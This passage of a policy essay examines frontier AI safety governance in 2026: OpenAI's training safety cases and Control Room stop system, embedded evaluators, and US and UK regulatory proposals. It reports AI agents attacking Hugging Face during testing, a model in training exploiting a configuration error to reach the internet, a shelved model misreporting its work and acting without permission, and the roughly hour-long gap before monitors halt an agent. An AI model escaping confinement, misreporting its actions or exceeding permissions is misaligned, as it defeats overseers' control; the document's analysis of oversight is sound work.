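The agents did this damage during a test, but developers' policies and the laws that rely on them apply mostly to models on or near the market. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" abilities. It required safeguards during development only for a model that reached the next level, "Critical". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, applied its risk assessments to models already deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they would evade oversight. A regulator that could refuse a safety case at release, as HSE can before a platform operates, would have had no occasion to examine the July tests.

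OpenAI itself asked for legislation. Writing for the company, Lehane (2026) conceded in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks. He called for a law requiring developers to promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems their models break into during development or evaluation. Hugging Face had detected the attack on its own, but a victim with a weaker security team might not.

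### The procedure OpenAI proposed

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that cover training. They apply to reinforcement learning (RL), a stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for attempts that a grader scores highly. A model can learn to cheat if cheating earns a high score. Frontier RL runs can also give a capable model access to tools and networks before anyone knows how well it will behave.

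OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Bu Shuqing's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the steps. The documentation has to cover how the team trains the model to behave as intended, confines it and monitors what it does. Another employee then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must respond.

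The case next goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run. The senior manager in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI would consider this in performance reviews.

The dissenting report partly addresses Leveson's worry that people who argue for a system's safety overlook evidence against it. It resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues wanted outside experts to write. An employee knows more about the run than an outsider would, but may worry that dissenting will hurt their career at the company.

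Three vetoes are much safer than one only if they can fail for different reasons. If all three reviewers rely on the same monitoring data and the data are wrong, the second and third vetoes may add almost no protection.

Under the guidelines, a run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a fixed time. Staff must have a plan for pausing every affected run at once if they discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that staff should be able to trace where else the company has used a misaligned model, for example to grade another model's work, so that they can undo its influence.

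OpenAI's internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can see the safety case, and auditors should get enough access to check its claims. After a serious incident, researchers investigate the cause and keep the rest of the company informed. OpenAI would notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings and operational changes when the investigation ends.

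The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the full list would put OpenAI far ahead of existing practice. He wanted the company to count an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it. Otherwise, a model that keeps trying to escape could look safe until one attempt succeeds. He also doubted that these steps would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

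OpenAI made a similar concession, calling full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledging that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. The Indian Express also reported OpenAI's caveat that the guidelines cover only RL training, not a model's use inside the company or its release. The guidelines still move the safety argument into development, where Feakins and colleagues say much of it belongs.

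### What OpenAI says is in force

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says that the company has made safety cases part of its normal process and now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to customers. The company trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments in which the models use tools.

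Earlier that month OpenAI had announced Control Room, a central system that can stop research jobs. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that researchers must link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. Before the model produces more output, software checks that the job still has permission to run. Output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order. If Control Room fails, the model cannot continue.

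This makes it harder for a hurried team to skip the safety case. But the software can confirm only that someone approved a case, so a weak case that passes review still unlocks the job.

The 35 seconds also cover only the last step. Under the arrangements OpenAI described in August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after detection. Monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a second model that monitors the one in training can now trigger the stop itself, which saves time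 if the second model detects the problem.

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned, considers such arrangements far from adequate. In an essay summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he cites an incident where a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He argues that OpenAI fixes problems after they appear, and that AI companies work with much less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear and aviation industries.

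### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI has stopped work several times since July. Immediately after the attack, it paused the use of frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It also suspended RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said teams could not proceed until they met the new requirements, however long that took.

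On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system caught it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

About a week after that incident, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission and to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

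No regulator ordered these stops, and they delayed OpenAI's research and releases, so they are good evidence that the company will sometimes accept delays for safety. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence than the pauses, because a model that misleads its users is also a poor product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The company also still had a new model to sell, since GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month before, and it hoped to train later models from the same base.

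None of the three decisions tested the veto. Both pauses began before OpenAI published the guidelines, and the third decision was about a release, which the guidelines do not cover. It remains unclear whether one executive could stop an expensive run that the others wanted to continue.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for an extended period. Altman promised to do the same and to give them "employee-like access".

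In October, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR. METR's staff would get office space, hardware and access to internal tools and systems, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in the Hindustan Times. Anthropic told employees to share information with them, except in categories it thought too likely to leak, such as its model designs.

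OpenAI first ran a pilot with two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two published reports |
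| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This falls well short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four seemed allowed to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees,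 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The narrow subjects are a more serious limit. In September OpenAI had made independent review of safety cases its top priority for outside audits, according to *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026). Auditors were to check whether data supported the company's claims and whether staff had followed the stated conditions at every stage. Transluce will see some safety-case documents, and Apollo will test claims that matter to any safety case. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broader survey that included internal incidents.

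The publication terms give Apollo some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, as they did with METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report.

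Employees may still hesitate to speak openly. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after investigating their contacts with an outside researcher. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Whoever is right, a colleague who has to write a dissenting report or answer an evaluator's questions has reason to be more careful.

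### Judged by the offshore standard

OpenAI's executives accept the safety cases for their own company's training runs, whereas an oil company had to satisfy HSE, which did not profit from the platform. One reviewer, the head or vice-president of research, may be the manager responsible for the run. The head of safety is not clearly independent either. The newsletter aidatumpoint reported in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that the safety teams answer to Glaese, who answers to the chief research officer. If so, a head of safety who vetoes a run could be blocking a project that their own superiors want. Britain moved responsibility for offshore safety out of the Department of Energy because of a similar conflict.

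OpenAI could fairly reply that no outside authority can keep up with its research. HSE had two years to assess the first safety cases, but a training run can change within days, and the people who understand it best work for the company. A regulator could still approve the general procedure and inspect a sample of the cases, but no regulator has the power to require this of OpenAI today.

Some people who can see OpenAI's safety cases do not decide on them. The board committee has access, and outside evaluators see what their agreements allow. The public is promised an account only after a serious incident, when the safety case has failed.

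The board committee is the main check on a decision to proceed despite objections. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, while the committee oversees the decision. The committee can also delay a release, as Tweakers reported in *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* when OpenAI made it an independent board committee. The November account is looser about individual reviews, saying only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

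Operating an oil platform without an accepted safety case is a crime, whereas OpenAI's leaders would be breaking the company's own guideline if they continued a training run over a colleague's veto. California could seek a penalty under SB 53 if the guideline were part of OpenAI's published safety framework, but the company could change the framework first.

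## American proposals for mandatory testing and powers to block release, 2026

Only a law could take that choice away from the company. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and several members of Congress proposed national rules for frontier AI in the United States. Most wanted outside testing of the most capable models, but they disagreed about whether anyone should be able to block a release.

### The executive order and the accord

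The federal government already examines some frontier models before release, with the developers' consent. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order assigned a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework for these reviews. The White House finished the framework by early August but kept it secret. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive".

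The companies may not have acted entirely voluntarily. On 12 June, American export restrictions forced Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the review process had no published criteria in its first eight weeks and no legal basis beyond government pressure. The US government has therefore already taken frontier models off the market without the public procedure that a testing law would create.

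De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release, but wants it to publish the abilities that trigger a review. She points to export controls on encryption, where the government published the relevant key lengths but kept its assessment methods classified. Semafor's *View* defends the secrecy, arguing that officials have little to reveal yet because most knowledge of AI safety is in private companies. On this account, the reviews mainly give the government early warning of new hacking abilities. That warning may be useful, but it gives the public no reason to think that a reviewed model is safe.

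On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, so a company would face no penalty under it for ignoring its auditor.

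### How a government test differs from a safety case

In a government test, officials examine the model themselves. They might give it a series of hacking exercises and record how many it solves. The developer must let them use the model but, unlike in a safety case, doesn't have to argue that the model is safe.

If 30 days of testing leave officials unsure whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, the model goes on sale unless the law puts the burden of proof on the developer.

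A regulator can combine a test with a safety case. Officials who know classified details about weapons can set tests that a developer would not think of or would prefer to avoid, and the developer then has to account for the results in its safety case.

### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its blueprint for a federal law, on 2 June. Its main requirement is pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models. Testing would be compulsory, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in a commentary of the same name for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release.

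The blueprint also contains part of a safety case. Developers would assess the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, misalignment and loss of control, and explain why the remaining risks are "appropriately managed". They would also report progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Each year, an outside firm would audit whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. But developers could release a system without any authority accepting their explanation. Liability for severe harm would probably be the strongest incentive, but Khan notes that OpenAI states it only as a principle.

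OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism" because Congress would adopt what California, New York and Illinois have already enacted, then override ("preempt") the states' own laws on the same risks. Khan's main worry is that preemption could come before the federal system is ready. Congress could override state laws in a day, but there is no accepted way yet to measure RSI or loss of control, and CAISI would have to develop one. California's law could therefore disappear years before its replacement worked.

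On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. Besides the duty to notify organisations whose systems a model had broken into, the company wanted common testing protocols, compulsory monitoring for misaligned behaviour and alignment tests that would act as "gates" before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Such a gate would be stronger than the June test, provided that someone outside the company could block deployment.

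### Anthropic's June framework

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which includes ways for the government to stop a release. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The financial condition, more than the computing threshold, limits which developers are covered. At the speed the *Thomson* report gives for B200 chips, 10^25 FLOP takes about 1.9 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour, that would cost less than $8 million, which many start-ups could afford. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, had already argued for regulating large developers instead of particular models. They reason that a system's risks increasingly depend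 on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, so a threshold based on training soon goes out of date. However, a small company with a dangerous model would escape rules that cover only large developers. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on abilities may become necessary as training gets cheaper.

A covered developer would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. It would publish a safety framework, a report on each new model that is materially more capable in one of these areas, and a risk report at least every six months. The risk report would also cover any substantially riskier models the company uses internally. Anthropic wants readers to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion to someone who has seen all the company's information.

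Within six months of the law passing, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models, then publish a review stating where it disagreed. METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports work in much the same way, so Anthropic is largely asking Congress to make its own practice compulsory.

For blocking a release, Anthropic offers a set of options. In the main one, a government agency could act on any of four grounds:

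- The developer has not completed or published the required documents or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could fine the developer or ban it from releasing further models until it corrected the fault. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use. The first three grounds would let the agency act when a developer's evidence was poor, without proving that the model was dangerous. This would move part of the burden of proof to the developer.

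Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency. One would require it to seek these remedies in court. Another, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If government scientists found a dangerous ability that the company and its evaluator had both missed, they could not block the model on that basis. They would have to persuade the evaluator or find fault with the evaluation. This limit would waste the classified knowledge that makes a government test valuable.

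### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic acknowledges that companies might choose the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random, and that a common industry fund could pay them. Each company would pay into the fund whether or not it liked the results, so an evaluator would have less to lose from giving a harsh review.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more centralised arrangement in July. The industry would fund a standards body under federal oversight. American stockbrokers already pay for a similar body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for them and can fine or expel them, while a federal commission supervises it. Its power depends on firms that deal with the public generally having to belong. Companies would take part in Hassabis's body voluntarily at first, so a company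 that disliked its standards could stay out.

### Anthropic's October draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a small number of congressional offices. The bill was much narrower than the June framework. It would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated AI research, the fourth risk in the June framework, would not be a ground for blocking a model.

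According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce under the bill, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

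Anthropic's draft uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to determine which models the government may stop, whereas California's SB 53 uses them to help determine which risks a company has to write about. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* objects that officials could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people, or one that enabled large-scale fraud. Existing law covers some of these harms, since fraud is illegal with or without AI, but prosecuting criminals does not remove their access to the model.

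The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle than the numbers. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is

0.01 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year

This is twice the bill's figure of 50, yet a judge could reasonably find that a risk with a 1 per cent chance of happening this year is not imminent. The evaluator would also have to establish the risk, and if its tests were inconclusive, the model would stay on the market. The draft therefore leaves the burden of proof on the government, although it combines a developer's own testing with outside evaluation.

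Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had offered. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives.

The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June Anthropic had said that Congress should do this only if it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, replied to critics that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the section on state laws and make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft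 Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a weak draft shows lawmakers what it will settle for.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei asked for much more in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", an essay he published on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier.

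Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. A government agency, or outside bodies it licensed, would test models and audit companies. If the risk was unacceptable, the authorities could follow a defined procedure to stop training, internal use or release. Independent evaluators would work inside each developer with nearly the same access as an employee. The authorities could also halt a model that reached a given level of ability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

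This is the closest either company has come to proposing a mandatory safety case, because a developer would have to provide evidence before training and could lose permission to continue if its safeguards were inadequate. The remaining difference from the offshore regime is that a training run could apparently go ahead unless an official stopped it.

Amodei also moved away from the October draft's position on state laws. He wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that following the law should not protect a company from being sued if it had been careless.

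Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but doubts that the required risk assessments would have much effect. Someone has to decide what they must contain and whether they are good enough, and a company that wanted to meet only the letter of the law probably could. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

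### A waiting period for self-improvement

The remaining principle, a speed limit, would require a developer that had trained a substantially more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent a cycle in which each model builds a better successor before people have had time to study it.

The effect could be large if such a cycle began. A company that needed 120 days to produce each model, and immediately used each one to develop the next, would go through about three generations a year. A 60-day wait would cut that to two, and a 90-day wait to about 1.7. The real effect would be smaller, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait.

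Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. In the same example, that would still allow about 2.7 generations a year. During the 14 days, staff may use the new model for safety and security research but not for research meant to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides for itself which research falls into each category. A regulator would also have difficulty telling them apart, because a tool that finds errors in training code, for example, makes the next model both safer and cheaper to train.

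### Anthropic's delayed training run

Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, from November to January. He said the delay of at least six weeks was to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. The company said it might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It had already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

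Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. The company had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. That prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement to investors carries legal penalties, but it doesn't show how much the delay cost. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had new products to sell while it waited.

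### Shared thresholds for all developers

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. They argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the model was doing.

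Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree on common measures of progress. OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

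where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly as models improve, so it could give early warning that a model is approaching a threshold. But two companies can compare their figures only if they use the same text and allow for the different ways their models divide it into tokens. A model trained on that text will also score too well. Most importantly, perplexity does not measure what a model can do once its developer has trained it to use tools, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous because they could act.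 OpenAI recognises that it would need other tests as well.

Like a safety case, the proposal places the burden of proof on the developer, but it does not specify who would judge the evidence or any penalty. Altman and Brockman accept that applying the standards will require judgement, so the choice of judge is especially important. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

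| Scheme | Who judges | What the judge can stop | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | Federal reviewers, in secret | Nothing under the order itself | The developer may release the model |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI | Nothing | The developer may release the model |
| Anthropic's framework, June | An evaluator, then an agency or court | Release, and in extreme cases existing use | The agency can act if the evaluation was inadequate |
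| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use | The model stays available |
| Amodei's principles, November | A government agency | Training, internal use and release | The agency could intervene if the required standards were not met |
| Altman and Brockman's thresholds, November | Not specified | Not specified | The developer should not cross the threshold |

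### Objections and replies

Critics suspect that the largest companies want rules that only they can afford. The Next Web observes that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's September list, while a smaller competitor would have to build a new department. Khan compares OpenAI's compulsory audits and tests to a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it tried to enter the frontier market. Anthropic answers this objection better than OpenAI does, because a company with $500 million in AI revenue can afford an evaluator. OpenAI's blueprint does not settle the threshold or who pays.

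Companies could also gain influence over the regulator after the law passes. Khan warns that an agency which keeps revising its standards will tend to listen to whoever knows most about the technology, and notes that OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the companies. She recommends public consultation and a published reason for each change. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan commentary, goes further, claiming that Anthropic and its associates control the organisations that would evaluate all the companies. The field is small and some of its members have close ties, which is a good reason to require disclosure of funding and to assign evaluators at random. But the claim of control fits poorly with METR's published criticism of Anthropic's risk report.

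The Trump administration objects mainly that regulation would slow American companies down and help China. Amodei replies that the United States can restrict China's access to advanced chips and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Altman has written that competitive pressure cannot justify recklessness. Both men run companies that are ahead, so they would lose less from a slowdown than their rivals would.

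Others think the companies' proposals are too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first. This is an argument against a unilateral halt, and it has much less force against one that China also joined and that each side could verify.

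The government's shortage of testing expertise is a more practical problem. The government has classified intelligence and knows a great deal about weapons, but Khan notes that it lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and enough people who can use them. Private evaluators could fill part of the gap, but Khan suggests that a government team might be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that policymakers could begin with lighter rules and strengthen them as evaluators gain experience.

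Officials could also misuse a blocking power for political ends. Anthropic has particular reason to worry, since the Pentagon banned it in February after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard and would let a developer challenge a decision quickly in court. These protections matter more if the law gives officials the wider discretion that a real safety case requires.

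Under competition law, a court may treat a voluntary agreement between rival companies to delay their products as an illegal restriction of supply, even if they made it for safety. Amodei said in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman answered that companies did not need an exemption to begin. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he gives OpenAI's own safety cases for training as an example of what a company can do alone. Both can be right, because publishing a safety standard is much less risky than agreeing on a release date. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would remove the need for an agreement.

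### The prospects in Congress

None of the companies' proposals had become law by the end of November. OpenAI's blueprint and the November essays are outlines, and Anthropic described its October text as a draft for discussion. The body Hassabis proposed could start without legislation but would need it to make membership compulsory.

In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer. It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. They had earlier released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require independent audits and security testing. In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune has worked on a bill about catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican. Bipartisan support is unusual on this subject, although the parties still disagree about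 preemption of state laws.

The administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Trump cancelled the first signing of the June order because he did not want the government to slow innovation. He has also dismissed calls for a slower pace as the work of "negative forces". In October, *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* in The Business Times reported that his administration had rejected calls for more oversight.

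The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could still veto a bill, and Congress could override him only with a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

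## British and international proposals at the end of 2026

Most of the leading developers outside China are American companies, so an American law would bind them. A British law would reach far fewer, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. AISI tests developers' models only when they agree. In November 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a British regulator with the power to stop dangerous work, and the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for an agreement among the G20.

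### The Commons committee's recommendations

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has eleven members from three parties, can question ministers and companies but cannot make law. On 13 October it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, and then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, complained afterwards that senior officials had admitted the government still had not decided how or when to act, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

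The companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But according to SCL, a British society for technology law, they apply different safety thresholds, and each judges whether its own systems meet them.

Five weeks later, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence before deployment and give independent evaluators meaningful access. They would need a new assessment after any material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use, which would presumably include letting a chatbot run code on its own.

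A new regulator would enforce these duties. It could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban deployment, and suspend a service already in use. Because the powers cover training and testing, they could apply to an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face, if the developer was subject to British law.

The committee treats models that nobody can recall as a separate problem. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), no order can withdraw the copies, so the regulator has to act before publication, when it has the least evidence about how people will use the model.

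Developers would have to report near misses as well as incidents. This is broader than California's rule, under which a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Staff are often the only people who know about a near miss, and former employees told the committee that contracts and financial penalties discouraged them from speaking out. The committee therefore wants protected channels for whistleblowers.

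### Ministers, AISI and a new regulator

Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The committee gives the first task to ministers because they answer to Parliament. Testers can measure how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous experiment, but their results don't determine how much of that danger is worth accepting in return for better medicines.

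AISI's work has depended on developers' voluntary cooperation and on its ability to recruit good researchers, and the committee wants to protect both. Developers may be less candid with scientists who can also fine them, which is a practical reason to have a separate regulator. Scientific panels separate assessment from regulation for a similar reason.

The offshore regime divided the work differently. HSE published its own limits on risk and also judged whether each operator met them. Under the committee's plan, the regulator would need ministers to set limits precise enough to enforce, which will be difficult for rare disasters. HSE suggested in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site was intolerable if its chance exceeded 1 in 5,000 a year. Suppose ministers applied that limit to each of thirty frontier models, and every model was exactly at the limit.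 The expected number of such accidents would be

30 × 1/5,000 = 0.006 a year

or about one every 170 years. Ministers would have to decide whether to limit the risk from each model or from all of them together, and how much stricter to be about accidents that could kill thousands. Researchers also doubt that anyone can yet estimate these probabilities reliably, so ministers may have to define the limits by what a model can do.

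Ministers also have a commercial interest in the outcome. The committee calculates from OECD productivity estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and it hopes that Britain will export AI testing services. The Department of Energy had a similar conflict over offshore oil. In response, the committee says that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, how to challenge them and who acts when a company breaches them. This openness would expose a weak limit, but a minister with a majority in Parliament could still keep it.

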